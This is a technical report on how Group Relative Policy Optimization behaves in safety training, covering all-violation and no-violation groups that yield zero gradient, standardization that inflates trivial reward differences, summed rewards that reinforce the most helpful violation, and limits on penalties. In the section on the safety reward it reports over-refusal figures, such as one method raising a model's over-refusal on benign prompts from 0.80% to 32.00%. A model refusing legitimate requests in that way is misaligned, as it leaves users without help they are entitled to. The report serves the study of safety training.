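# GRPO when every sampled answer is a violation, or none is

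## How GRPO scores answers against one another

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm for language models. Shao, Wang and colleagues introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) as a way to train a model on mathematics problems with fewer computing resources. Wolfe's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* calls it the most common reinforcement learning algorithm for training open reasoning models. Developers also use it in safety training to teach a model to stop giving answers that break some rule.

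GRPO samples several answers to one prompt and scores each against the others, so an answer counts as good if it did better than the rest of its group. This works as long as the answers differ meaningfully. If all of them break the safety rule, or none does, the comparison provides no training signal. If they differ only trivially, the calculation can turn that difference into a large one.

### Sampling, rewarding, updating

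A language model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Reinforcement learning texts call the model a policy and write this probability as π(y|x), for answer y to prompt x. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a training loop that repeats three steps many times: the policy generates answers to training prompts, a reward model scores them, and an optimizer slightly changes the policy's parameters based on the scores. An answer's score is its reward, r(y).

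The aim is to raise the average reward, which is the sum over all possible answers of π(y|x) × r(y). Nobody can list all possible answers, so the optimizer needs a way to estimate the gradient (the direction in which to change the parameters) from a few samples. A small identity from calculus, ∇log π = ∇π / π, provides it:

∇J = Σ r(y) ∇π(y|x) = Σ π(y|x) r(y) ∇log π(y|x)

Here J is the average reward and ∇ means "gradient with respect to the parameters". The right-hand side, called the policy gradient, is an average over answers drawn from the model itself, so we can estimate it by sampling. We sample an answer, then move the parameters to raise its log-probability, by an amount proportional to its reward. The oldest algorithm built on this idea is REINFORCE. As Murphy (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning*, its update makes the sampled behaviour more likely if the weight is positive,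 and less likely otherwise.

### What a baseline is for

The raw reward makes a poor weight. Suppose a safe answer earns 11 and a violation (an answer that breaks the safety rule) earns 10. Every sampled answer then gets a strong, nearly equal upward push, so which answers gain probability in a given step depends mostly on which ones were sampled. With enough samples, safe answers would gain probability at the expense of violations, because they get the stronger push and probabilities have to sum to one. But a training step has only a handful of samples per prompt.

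The standard fix is to subtract a constant b, called the baseline, from every reward. With b = 10.25, the safe answer gets a weight of +0.75 and the violation −0.25, so the update has the right sign for both. Subtracting b does not change the gradient on average. The baseline contributes b × Σ ∇π(y|x), which equals b times the gradient of Σ π(y|x), and that gradient is zero because the probabilities always sum to 1. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) includes this proof in its derivation of GRPO. Subtracting b does change the variance, which is how much the estimate differs from one batch of samples to the next.

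The advantage is the reward minus the baseline. It determines whether training raises or lowers the probability of a sampled answer, and how strongly. A natural baseline is the current model's expected reward on the prompt. If safe answers earn 1 and violations earn 0, this expected reward is the probability that the model's answer is safe, which we call the safe rate, p.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm that GRPO is based on, estimates the expected reward by training a second network, the value model, to predict the eventual reward from the text so far. Shao and colleagues objected to the value model for two reasons. It is typically about as large as the policy, so it adds a lot of memory and computation. It is also hard to train well, because the reward usually arrives only at the last token while the value model has to be accurate at every token.

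GRPO instead samples a group of G answers to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. DeepSeekMath used G = 64, and many later experiments use 8. Shao and colleagues also argue that scoring answers relative to their group suits reward models, which usually learn from comparisons between answers to the same question.

The group mean is a cruder instrument than a value model in two ways. It contains nothing about the prompt beyond the G rewards in hand, whereas a value model carries over what earlier training steps taught it. And it includes the reward of the very answer it helps to score, so the one-line proof above, which needs a baseline that does not depend on the sampled answer, does not quite apply. This second defect turns out to be harmless. Working through the average, the other G − 1 rewards contribute zero bias and the answer's own reward shrinks the expected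 gradient by a factor of (G − 1)/G, or 7/8 for a group of eight. The direction is unchanged. (This holds for the plain difference, reward minus group mean. The original GRPO goes on to divide by another quantity that also depends on the sampled rewards.)

### The formula

The GRPO advantage of answer number i is

A_i = (r_i − mean) / (std + eps)

with these symbols:

- r_i is the reward of answer i, where i runs from 1 to G.
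- mean is the average of the G rewards in the group.
- std is the standard deviation of the same G rewards, a measure of how far they typically lie from the mean.
- eps is a very small positive constant that prevents division by zero.

The result is the standardized advantage. Shao and colleagues print the formula without eps, while Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, include it. In most groups it makes no visible difference. (Papers often use the same Greek letter for eps and for a second constant, the clipping range described below. The two have nothing to do with each other.)

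GRPO divides by the standard deviation to put prompts of different difficulty on a common scale, according to *When Right Meets Wrong* (Li, Lan and Qi, 2026). Some later methods leave out this division.

Papers on GRPO compute the standard deviation in two ways. The population version, which Li and colleagues write out, divides the sum of squared distances from the mean reward by G and takes the square root. The sample version divides by G − 1 instead, and the derivation in *SPPO* (2026) starts from it. The sample version gives a larger standard deviation and therefore smaller advantages, equal to the population ones multiplied by √((G − 1)/G). The difference is below 1% for G = 64, about 6% for G = 8 and nearly 30% for G = 2, which matters when comparing numbers from two codebases. Standard deviations below are population ones unless the text states otherwise.

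Every token in an answer gets the same advantage A_i, which matters for long answers. Mishra and colleagues derive this from the reward arriving only at the end, so that it can't be used to separate the decisive step from the filler. If a model opens with two polite sentences and then gives forbidden instructions, GRPO penalizes the polite sentences as heavily as the instructions.

### The rest of the objective

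GRPO maximizes an objective that, for each token, multiplies the advantage A_i by the ratio of the token's probability under the updated model to its probability under the model that generated the samples. The objective also clips this ratio, so moving it far from 1 on a single batch gains nothing. At the first update after sampling, the ratio is exactly 1, so the gradient is the advantage times the gradient of the log-probability, averaged over the answer's tokens. DeepSeekMath updated the policy only once per round of sampling, so the clipping had no effect.

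Two further terms stand next to this one and do not depend on the rewards:

- The KL penalty (after Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ) grows as the model drifts from a fixed reference model, usually the one from which training started. Shao and colleagues gave it a coefficient of 0.04.
- The entropy bonus rewards the model for spreading its probability over many different answers, which keeps it exploring. The original GRPO objective has no such term, but Chen and colleagues describe it as a common addition.

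PPO implementations for language models usually subtract the KL penalty from the reward, token by token. In GRPO, Shao and colleagues moved the penalty out of the reward to keep the advantage simple. This also matters for safety training, because two violations with different wording now get the same reward. If the penalty were included, their rewards would differ slightly.

### The safety reward

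In mathematics, a program can often check an answer against the known solution. A safety rule usually needs a judge, often another language model, to decide whether an answer breaks it. This report follows Chen and colleagues' analysis in giving a safe answer a reward of 1 and a violation a reward of 0. The main variant is a graded score, such as 0.2 or 0.85, that depends on how bad the judge finds the answer. The formula is the same for both, but yes-or-no scores tie constantly, which graded scores almost never do.

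The type of prompt also matters. A harmful prompt asks for something the rule forbids, such as instructions for making a weapon. A benign prompt is a legitimate request, even if it sounds dangerous. On benign prompts, the safety reward gives almost no guidance, because a refusal breaks no rule and earns the same 1 as a helpful answer. Chen and colleagues therefore define the goal of safety training as safety summed over the harmful prompts plus a weighted measure of usefulness summed over the benign ones. Evaluations follow the same split. *ThinkSafe* (2026), for example, reports the rate of harmful responses on three sets of harmful prompts and the rate of over-refusal on benign prompts from the XSTest test.

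Training can reduce harmful responses while sharply increasing over-refusal. In the comparison by Chen and colleagues, the DirectRefusal training method lowered a small Qwen3 model's harmful-response rate on one benchmark, HarmBench, from 38.21% to 33.06%, but its over-refusal rate on XSTest rose from 0.80% to 32.00%. Below, "prompt" means a harmful prompt unless described as benign.

### A worked group

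If a group of G = 8 answers to a harmful prompt contains two safe answers and six violations, the rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.

The mean is 2/8 = 0.25. Each safe answer lies 0.75 above it and each violation 0.25 below. The squared distances are 0.5625 (twice) and 0.0625 (six times), which add up to 1.5. Dividing by 8 gives 0.1875, and the square root of that is the standard deviation, 0.433. With eps too small to matter, the advantages are:

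- each safe answer: 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73
- each violation: −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58

Training therefore raises the probability of the two safe answers and lowers that of the six violations, with three times as much force on each safe answer as on each violation. (With the sample standard deviation the numbers would be +1.62 and −0.54.)

For yes-or-no rewards, Li and colleagues show that the scores depend only on q, the fraction of safe answers in the group. A rewarded answer gets +√((1 − q)/q) and an unrewarded one gets −√(q/(1 − q)). With q = 0.25 these are √3 and −1/√3, the two values above. If only one answer in eight were safe, it would get +2.65 and each violation −0.38. If six were safe, each would get only +0.58. So the same safe answer can score three times as high in a group of eight with two safe answers as in one with six.

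The fraction q is only an estimate of the safe rate p. For a prompt with p = 0.25, a group of eight answers contains exactly two safe ones about 31% of the time. In the other groups, the advantages differ even though the model has not changed.

The eight advantages sum to zero, because two of them total 2 × √3 ≈ 3.46 in magnitude and the other six total 6 × 1/√3 ≈ 3.46 with the opposite sign. This holds for every group and every kind of reward. The rewards sum to G times their mean, so their differences from the mean sum to zero, and dividing all the differences by the same number keeps the sum at zero. Mishra and colleagues prove this property for the version without the division, and add that a higher advantage for one answer must be offset by lower ones for the others.

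For the two-of-eight group, the average push over the eight answers equals 0.433 times a difference: the average direction that makes the safe answers more likely, minus the average direction that makes the violations more likely. Li and colleagues put the whole GRPO objective in this form. The update contrasts two sets of answers, so each set needs at least one member.

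## Uniform groups: why all violations and no violations look the same

An update that contrasts safe answers with violations needs at least one of each, but a group of eight answers to the same prompt often contains only one kind. A group is uniform if all its answers get the same reward. Under a yes-or-no safety reward, a uniform group is either all-violation, where every reward is 0, or no-violation, where every reward is 1. All other groups are mixed. Papers also call uniform groups degenerate, silent, zero-variance or collapsed.

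### Why every advantage is zero

Suppose all G answers get the same reward c. Then:

- mean = (c + c + … + c) / G = c
- r_i − mean = c − c = 0, for every answer
- std = 0, because no reward lies any distance from the mean
- A_i = 0 / (0 + eps) = 0, for every answer

The group's contribution to the gradient is the sum, over its answers, of A_i times the direction that makes answer i more likely. In a uniform group every A_i is zero, so the sum is zero whatever the answers contain, as He, Sun and colleagues (2026) note in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*. Clipping changes nothing, since the clipped ratio is still multiplied by zero. Reusing the same samples for several updates doesn't help either, because their advantages stay at zero.

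Without eps, the last line would be 0/0. *ExTra* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard convention of setting the advantage to zero in that case. A variant called Dr. GRPO subtracts the group mean from the reward but doesn't divide, so its advantage is already zero after the second line.

Suppose one model always complies with a request for instructions to build a weapon, and another always refuses. We sample eight answers from each, and the judge correctly scores every answer from the first model 0 and every answer from the second 1. Subtracting the group means, 0 and 1, removes the difference in reward between the groups, so all sixteen advantages are 0 and GRPO's reward term updates neither model. This is fine for the model that always refuses, but the model that always complies is the one safety training is supposed to fix.

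A harsher penalty doesn't help. If every violation scores −100 instead of 0, the mean of an all-violation group is also −100, so every advantage is still zero. With the original formula, the size of the penalty makes no difference in mixed groups either. In the group with two safe answers and six violations, the safe answers still score 1 and the mean is −74.75, so each safe answer lies 75.75 above it. The standard deviation is 43.7, which is 101 times the old value of 0.433, and the advantages are +1.73 and −0.58, the same as before. With the mean-centred advantage, the harsher penalty makes every advantage in a mixed group 101 times larger, but the advantages in a uniform group are still zero.

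### How often it happens

The chance of a uniform group depends on the safe rate p and the group size G. The model draws its G answers independently, so the chance that all of them are safe is p × p × … × p = p^G, and the chance that all of them are violations is (1 − p)^G. Both can't happen at once, so

P(uniform group) = p^G + (1 − p)^G

For p = 0.1 and G = 8, the second term is 0.9^8 = 0.43 and the first is one in a hundred million.

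| Safe rate p | Uniform, G = 4 | Uniform, G = 8 | Uniform, G = 64 | Groups of 8 sampled per mixed group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 0.8% | about 0% | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 66% | 43% | 0.1% | 1.8 |
| 0.05 | 81% | 66% | 4% | 3.0 |
| 0.01 | 96% | 92% | 53% | 13 |
| 0.001 | 99.6% | 99% | 94% | 125 |

The formula gives the same result for p and 1 − p, so the row for 0.01 also applies to a model that is safe 99% of the time. Larger groups help a lot in the middle rows and much less in the last one. At p = 0.001, even a group of 64 answers, the size used in the DeepSeekMath runs, would usually contain only violations.

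Almost every group has no violations when a model is already nearly safe. Suppose it violates the rule once in 10,000 answers. With eight answers per group, about one group in 1,250 contains a violation (the exact chance is 1 − 0.9999^8 ≈ 0.0008), so a training run of 4,000 groups would contain about three violations. The original formula pushes strongly against each one, at −2.65 compared with +0.38 for each of the seven safe answers, but the other 1,249 groups have no effect on the reward term. A developer who wants to get from one violation in 10,000 to one in a million therefore has very little to train on.

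### Why average accuracy understates the problem

Putting a model's average safe rate into the formula nearly always underestimates the share of uniform groups, because the safe rate varies between prompts. If half the prompts have p = 0.02 and the other half p = 0.98, the average is 0.5, for which the table gives 0.8% uniform groups. The true share is 85%, because that is how often each prompt produces a uniform group.

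Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* that the error always has this sign. The function p^G + (1 − p)^G is convex (it curves upward), because its second derivative, G(G − 1)[p^(G−2) + (1 − p)^(G−2)], is never negative. By Jensen's inequality, the function's average over prompts is therefore at least its value at the average p. The gap grows as p varies more across prompts. It could plausibly vary a lot across safety prompts, since a model may almost always refuse blunt requests but almost always comply when a request is disguised in a particular way.

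### Measured rates

Nie and colleagues trained the open model Qwen3.5-9B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. With four answers per group (G = 4), 69% of the 800 groups they logged were uniform, with about 55% all wrong and 14.5% all right. Based on the base model's accuracy of roughly 25%, we would expect only 32% to be uniform. Each optimizer step used four groups, so if the groups were independent, about 23% of the steps had no reward gradient.

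That figure comes from a single run with one random seed, and part of it may reflect the setup. Training cut answers off at 256 tokens, and a correct solution that runs over the limit counts as wrong. When the team sampled answers of up to 512 tokens for 200 random questions, the same base model got 81% right, against 25.5% in the main evaluation. They also looked at groups of two at the start of a run: 57.5% of prompts got two wrong answers and 22.5% got two right ones. That makes 80% uniform, against 56% predicted from the average. (Their headline number for this case, 90%, seems to come from putting the two-answer estimates back into the formula.)

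He et al. measured the rate of uniform groups in six Qwen2.5 models of five sizes, using G = 8 and 500 MATH competition problems. The rate ranged from 45% for the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) to 28% for the largest (14 billion). In their introduction, they describe these figures as shares of training batches, but they define the rate as the fraction of groups in a batch whose reward standard deviation is below one millionth. For the 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, the rate was 40%, with 24.8% of groups all wrong and 15.2% all right.

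That 40% is surprisingly high, because they selected problems that this same model solved 30–50% of the time, and the formula gives between 1% and 6% for such problems. Either the success rates moved far apart during training or the selection estimates were poor. In either case, choosing prompts of medium difficulty beforehand did not keep uniform groups rare.

The largest data set comes from *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026), which applies the formula to each problem in Big-Math instead of logging a training run. Big-Math contains 215,608 problems and records how many of 64 attempts by Llama-3.1-8B succeeded on each. By the formula, 44% of groups would be uniform at G = 8 and 17% at G = 64. Drawing groups of eight directly from the recorded attempts gave 43%, so the formula works well here.

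They also describe 11.2% of the problems as uniform at any group size because the model solved them 0 or 64 times out of 64, but 64 samples are too few to show this. A problem with a 1% success rate yields 64 failures out of 64 about half the time, and a large enough group would contain a success. Similarly, a harmful prompt that drew 64 refusals out of 64 might still draw a violation in a larger group.

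These figures are all for mathematics. When Liu, Qian and colleagues trained two small models to call software tools, only about 20% of prompts gave mixed groups, even though they had filtered the training data (*On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, 2026). The share of mixed groups could be higher or lower in safety training, depending on how the rate of safe answers varies across prompts, though in one safety run about half the groups consisted entirely of violations.

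### Is the zero a mistake?

With the mean-centred advantage, a correct method would not produce a substantial update from these groups, though two published descriptions suggest that it would. Nie and colleagues call the effect gradient starvation and treat it as a failure of GRPO. He and colleagues call it a pathology, since the verifier has given valid feedback and the update doesn't use it.

The argument starts from a different baseline. For answer i, let b_i be the average reward of the other G − 1 answers. This is the leave-one-out baseline. The rewards of the whole group add up to r_i + (G − 1) × b_i, so

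mean = (r_i + (G − 1) × b_i) / G

r_i − mean = ((G − 1)/G) × (r_i − b_i)

The mean-centred advantage is therefore the leave-one-out advantage times (G − 1)/G, an identity that Bay and Yearick also prove. In the group with two safe answers out of eight, the other seven rewards average 1/7 for each safe answer, so its leave-one-out advantage is 6/7. Multiplying by 7/8 gives 0.75, as before.

Since b_i does not depend on answer i, the leave-one-out update averages ∇p and the mean-centred update averages (G − 1)/G × ∇p. A slightly higher learning rate makes up the difference.

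This average already includes the uniform groups, which contribute zero, so all of it comes from the mixed groups. At p = 0.01, only 7.7% of groups of eight are mixed, and the average update from a mixed group is about 11 times ∇p (0.875 divided by 0.077). GRPO therefore loses nothing on average here, but its updates are rare and large.

(The result assumes independent answers and looks at the first update after sampling, before clipping matters. With the standardized advantage, the average update on a prompt is still a multiple of ∇p, but the multiple depends on p, where the mean-centred version has the same (G − 1)/G for every prompt. Uniform groups give zero either way.)

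The true gradient is also tiny when p is near 0. Let s₊ be the average direction that makes the safe answers more likely, and s₋ the same for the violations. Because all the probabilities add up to 1, p × s₊ + (1 − p) × s₋ = 0. The gradient of p is p × s₊, and combining the two equations gives

∇p = p(1 − p) × (s₊ − s₋)

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at p = 0.5, about 0.01 at p = 0.01 and about 0.001 at p = 0.001. So for the same contrast between safe answers and violations, the gradient on a prompt where the model almost always complies is about 25 times (p = 0.01) or 250 times (p = 0.001) smaller than on a prompt where it complies half the time.

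Even a perfect value model would change little. If it predicted p = 0.01 exactly, every answer in an all-violation group would get an advantage of 0 − 0.01 = −0.01 instead of 0. On average, these groups would then supply a fraction p(1 − p)^(G−1) of ∇p, or 0.9%, even though they make up 92% of all groups.

Uniform groups make updates less frequent, which can matter a great deal in a finite training run. If training visits a prompt ten times with p = 0.001 and G = 8, there is an 8% chance that at least one of the 80 answers is safe. In the other 92% of cases, the reward produces no update on that prompt, even though the expected update is correct. Across 245 training configurations, He and colleagues found that the share of uniform groups in the first 100 steps explained 62% of the variance in final accuracy. The configurations also differed in model size and problem difficulty, which affect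 both the share of uniform groups and final accuracy, so this is weaker evidence than it looks.

Mishra and colleagues describe the zero update as a natural curriculum, because GRPO concentrates on prompts at the edge of the model's ability and spends no updates on those it always or never solves. This is reasonable in mathematics, where a problem far beyond the model can wait. A harmful request that the model always fulfils is more urgent, and refusing it is hardly beyond the model's ability. Its gradient is small because safe answers are rare in the samples, regardless of how dangerous the violations are. So the zero is correct as an estimate of ∇p, but it doesn't help someone who needs the model to stop fulfilling this request.

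### What still moves the model on such a prompt

A zero advantage removes only the reward term, so up to three other things can still change the model's behaviour on the prompt. The effects of the first two are deduced from the form of the objective, not measured.

At the start of training the model is usually identical to the reference model, so the KL penalty has no effect. Later it pulls the model back toward the reference model. If the starting model complied with a request 40% of the time and the trained model now almost always refuses it, nearly every group is a no-violation group. The penalty then pulls the model back toward complying, and the reward term doesn't counteract this until a violation appears in a group. The penalty also pulls toward complying on a prompt where the starting model always complied. He and colleagues set the penalty's coefficient to zero, so their uniform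 groups did not have even this effect.

If developers add an entropy bonus, it may shift some probability to refusals when every sampled answer to a prompt is a violation, which makes a mixed group more likely. It may also shift some probability to violations when every answer is a refusal. The bonus does not depend on the judge's verdict, so it can't favour either.

**Updates from other prompts.** All prompts share the same weights, so an update from a mixed group on one prompt also changes the answers to the others. This is probably the most important of the three, because it carries information from the safety reward. Suppose mixed groups on other weapons requests raise the safe rate on our prompt from 0.001 to 0.05. With eight answers per group, the share of mixed groups rises from about one in 125 to about one in three, and the prompt starts to produce its own updates.

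A prompt whose group is uniform can improve through training on other prompts only if the prompts share weights. Bay and Yearick simulated 6,000 prompts, each with its own single parameter, so a uniform group left its prompt unchanged. In a real network, prompts do share weights. In one experiment by Nie and colleagues, with G = 8 and the standardized advantage, accuracy on 1,319 test questions rose from 25.5% to about 82%, although the model had trained on none of them and only mixed groups supplied a reward gradient. Part of that gain may come from learning to finish within the length limit, since the base model did well when given more tokens. But one would expect a general habit like this to transfer between prompts, and refusing harmful requests may be another such habit.

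Liu and colleagues also saw prompts move between uniform and mixed during training, which fits the same explanation, though chance alone will produce some of these moves. Prompts with only correct answers in one epoch (one pass through the training data) tended to have only correct answers in the next. For most of training, the probability of this was above 0.8 in one setting and above 0.9 in the other.

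How much this helps in safety training depends on how similar the difficult prompt is to the others. Refusals learned on similar requests probably help with a plainly worded weapons request. They may not help with an attack that hides the request in an unusual format, so the model could keep complying with it while its average safe rate improves.

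## Near-uniform groups: how trivial differences become large ones

Graded rewards almost never tie, so they rarely produce uniform groups, but they can produce near-uniform groups, whose rewards differ by amounts too small to matter. Standardizing the advantages gives these small differences the same weight as large ones.

### Why the size of a difference drops out

Suppose a judge scores answers from 0 (severe violation) to 1 (safe). The model gives eight answers to a request for weapon instructions, and all eight violate the rule. The judge scores them 0.010, 0.011 and so on up to 0.017. The mean is 0.0135 and the standard deviation is 0.00229. The top answer is 0.0035 above the mean, so its advantage is 0.0035 / 0.00229 = +1.53.

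In a second group the answers differ meaningfully, with scores rising in steps of 0.1 from 0.1 for a serious violation to 0.8 for a nearly safe answer. The mean is 0.45 and the standard deviation is 0.229, so the top answer's advantage is 0.35 / 0.229 = +1.53 again. In both groups the eight advantages are ±1.53, ±1.09, ±0.65 and ±0.22.

This happens whenever one set of rewards is a shifted and stretched copy of another. Replace every reward r with a × r + b, where a is positive:

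- The mean becomes a × mean + b, so each difference from the mean is a times as large and b is gone.
- The standard deviation also becomes a times as large.
- Dividing one by the other cancels a.

Here a = 100 and b = −0.9 turn the first group into the second. Subtracting the mean removes b but keeps a, so the top answer's advantage is +0.0035 in the first group and +0.35 in the second.

If the rewards in a group aren't all equal, the squares of the standardized advantages add up to the group size G, so a typical advantage has size 1 whatever the spread of the rewards. The least bad of eight nearly identical violations gets +1.53, while a safe answer in a group with six safe answers and two violations gets only +0.58.

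Some rescaling is useful because real differences in quality can produce only small differences in reward. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping*, compare two groups of four images using CLIPScore, an automatic measure of how well an image fits its text prompt. Scores range from 0.360 to 0.390 in the first group and from 0.366 to 0.369 in the second, yet both groups get advantages of ±1.342 and ±0.447. The researchers think the first group probably contains real differences in quality and the second mostly noise. But even the real differences are only a few hundredths, and without some rescaling they would hardly move the model.

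The effect depends on where the small differences come from. If the judge's scores track severity, dividing by the group's standard deviation lets the model learn from an all-violation group by pushing it toward milder violations. If the differences are random, each answer's expected advantage is zero and the updates cancel over many groups, but each update is still full-sized and disturbs the model. If the differences follow an irrelevant feature, such as length or polite wording, the updates add up, and the model learns that feature on prompts where every answer breaks the rule. To get some idea of which case applies, a developer can have the judge score the same answer several times and compare the spread of those scores with the spread within a group.

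### From zero to full size

If eight violations all score 0.01 and one score is raised by any positive amount t, that answer gets a standardized advantage of +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38, exactly as if it were the only safe answer in the group. At t = 0 all eight get zero, so the standardized advantage jumps as soon as the scores differ. The mean-centred advantage of the raised answer is 7t/8, which shrinks smoothly to zero as t does.

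The constant eps in the denominator softens the jump by multiplying every advantage by std / (std + eps), which is one half when the standard deviation equals eps and close to 1 when the standard deviation is much larger. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) gives 0.000001 as the default in verl-agent, an open-source framework for training language-model agents. An eps of that size matters only when rewards differ by about a millionth. It keeps rounding errors in the computed mean from turning into large advantages, but it has no visible effect on advantages when the judge reports scores to two or three decimals.

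The table shows how larger values would affect the top violation in the near-uniform group and a safe answer in the group with two safe answers and six violations.

| eps | Top violation, scores 0.010 to 0.017 | Safe answer, two safe of eight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | +1.53 | +1.73 |
| 0.0001 | +1.46 | +1.73 |
| 0.01 | +0.28 | +1.69 |
| 0.1 | +0.03 | +1.41 |

An eps of 0.01 would remove more than 80% of the push in the near-uniform group and only about 2% of it in the mixed group. As eps grows further, the formula turns into the mean-centred advantage divided by a constant. The right value depends on the scale of the reward, though. With scores from 0 to 10, eps would have to be ten times as large for the same effect. (These figures come from the formula and not from training runs.)

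Clipping limits the probability ratio, not the advantage (Wang, Basu and colleagues, 2026, *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*), so it does not reduce the jump.

GRPO can strongly reinforce a lucky guess. In a group of 16 answers to a multiple-choice question, a single correct answer gets an advantage of +3.87 whether the model reasoned its way there or picked an option at random. A yes-or-no safety reward has a similar weakness, because the judge can make mistakes. Suppose the model gives a safe answer once in 1,000 and the judge wrongly passes 1% of violations. About 0.8% of groups of eight then contain a real safe answer, but nearly 8% contain a violation that the judge has passed as safe. That violation usually gets an advantage of +2.65. Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation would still wrongly reinforce it, but with an advantage of 0.875, about a third as large.

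Removing the division did not help in their mathematics experiments, where answers were also scored only as right or wrong. GRPO and Dr. GRPO, which omits the division, both averaged 34.2% over eight benchmarks with a small Qwen2.5 model. Their method, which gives every correct answer the same advantage however many others in the group are correct, averaged 36.6%.

### When all eight violate but the total reward varies

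Many developers train on several rewards at once. The usual approach, according to Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, is to add them up and apply GRPO to the sum. For safety training the sum might be

r = w × safety + λ × helpfulness

where w and λ are weights that the developer chooses. Suppose all eight answers to a harmful request are violations with a safety score of 0, and their helpfulness scores run from 0.1 to 0.8. The group is uniform in safety, but the total rewards differ. The most helpful violation gets +1.53, and on a weapons request that is probably the clearest and most complete set of instructions.

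Changing the weights doesn't help. The safety term is the same for all eight answers, so w disappears when we subtract the mean. The helpfulness weight λ multiplies all the differences equally, so it cancels when we divide by the standard deviation. A developer could set w to 1,000 and λ to 0.001 and still get +1.53 for the most helpful violation, as long as eps is tiny.

The weights do matter in mixed groups, where a large w means that safety determines which answers gain probability. But mixed groups are rare on the prompts that need safety training most. With a safe rate of 0.01 and groups of eight, about 12 groups in 13 contain only violations. Updates from those groups teach the model to comply more usefully, so only about one update in 13 teaches it to refuse.

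With the mean-centred advantage, λ keeps its effect. The most helpful violation still gets a positive push, but one that shrinks along with λ.

OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes safety training in which the reward multiplies helpfulness by safety instead of adding them. Both are scored from 0 to 1. A severe violation gets a safety score of 0, a fully compliant answer gets 1, and borderline, low-severity violations fall in between. The description of the reward does not name a training algorithm, so what follows is what the same reward would do under GRPO.

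If all eight answers are severe violations, every product is 0 however helpful the answers are. They then tie, so GRPO does not reinforce the most helpful violation. This makes the product a clear improvement on the sum.

If all eight answers are borderline violations with a safety score of 0.1 and helpfulness from 0.1 to 0.8, the rewards run from 0.01 to 0.08. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the factor of 0.1, so the most helpful violation gets +1.53, as much as the most helpful answer in a group where every answer is safe. The low safety score is meant to discourage these answers, but it does so only when the group also contains answers with a higher safety score. The same happens if the judge gives severe violations 0.01 instead of exactly 0.

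**Standardizing each reward separately.** GDPO changes the order of the steps. It computes a standardized advantage for each reward on its own, adds these up, and then standardizes the sums over the whole batch. Liu and colleagues designed it for a loss of information that appears even with two answers and two yes-or-no rewards. If the totals are 0 and 1, GRPO gives the answers −0.71 and +0.71. It gives the same pair for totals of 0 and 2, although the better answer now satisfies both criteria instead of one. GDPO gives ±0.71 in the first case and ±1.41 in the second. (These values use the sample standard deviation.)

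In an all-violation group, the safety advantages are all zero and the helpfulness advantages are the same as before, so GDPO also pushes the most helpful violation up. But in GDPO the weights affect the size of that push, because they multiply the advantages after the group-level division, and the final division uses one number for the entire batch. With a weight of 1 on safety and 0.1 on helpfulness, the most helpful violation has an advantage of 0.15 before the final division, while a safe answer in a group with two safe answers has about 1.7. Under plain GRPO with the same weights, the two would get 1.5 and about 1.7.

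GDPO has a drawback in mixed groups. When a developer adds the rewards before standardizing, a large difference in safety makes a helpfulness difference of 0.001 negligible. GDPO standardizes helpfulness separately, which scales that 0.001 up to the size of a large difference, so only a small weight on helpfulness limits its effect.

Summing can also hide a difference in safety. Suppose two of three answers are helpful violations and the third is an unhelpful refusal, with yes-or-no scores for both qualities. Helpfulness is (1, 1, 0) and safety is (0, 0, 1). The total is 1 for every answer, so GRPO produces no update, even though the group contains both a safe answer and violations. With equal weights, GDPO's total advantage is also zero, because the helpfulness advantages (+0.58, +0.58, −1.15) and the safety advantages (−0.58, −0.58, +1.15) cancel. Liu and colleagues use the same pattern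 of scores as an example where GDPO gives non-zero advantages, but that is true only of each reward separately. The developer has to give safety more weight than helpfulness to get an update, and with unequal weights plain GRPO produces one as well.

### A limit on any single penalty

Dividing by the group's standard deviation inflates small differences in reward and shrinks large ones. In a group of eight, no answer can get an advantage below −2.65, however large its penalty.

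- All differences from the mean add up to zero, so the other G − 1 differences add up to +d.
- The squares of those G − 1 differences add up to at least d²/(G − 1), which they reach when all of them are equal.
- With the worst answer's own d², the sum of all squares is at least d² + d²/(G − 1) = d² × G/(G − 1).
- The sample standard deviation divides this by G − 1 and takes the root, so it is at least d × √G/(G − 1).
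- The worst answer's advantage is −d divided by the standard deviation, so it cannot be lower than −(G − 1)/√G.

For G = 8, this limit is −7/2.83 = −2.47 with the sample standard deviation and −√(G − 1) = −2.65 with the population standard deviation. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the sample version and shows that as one penalty grows, the advantage of every other answer in the group approaches +1/√G, which is 0.35 for eight answers.

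When the other seven answers tie, a single violation gets the lowest possible advantage, −2.65, however small its penalty. One mildly unsafe answer among seven safe ones therefore gets the same advantage as one with working instructions for a nerve agent. The severity of a violation affects training only through comparisons with other imperfect answers in the same group.

A very large penalty can also hide ordinary violations. Suppose a group has four safe answers with reward 1, three ordinary violations with reward 0 and one catastrophic answer with reward −100. The mean is −12 and the standard deviation is 33.3, so the safe answers get +0.39, the ordinary violations +0.36 and the catastrophic answer −2.65. If the catastrophic answer had scored 0 like the other violations, every safe answer would have got +1 and every violation −1. The ordinary violations get a positive advantage because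 the one extreme reward pulls the mean below 0. This also happens when the advantage is only mean-centred, but then the catastrophic answer gets −88, in proportion to its penalty. Dividing by the standard deviation reduces that to −2.65 and leaves a gap of only 0.03 between safe answers and ordinary violations, compared with 2 if the catastrophic answer had scored 0.

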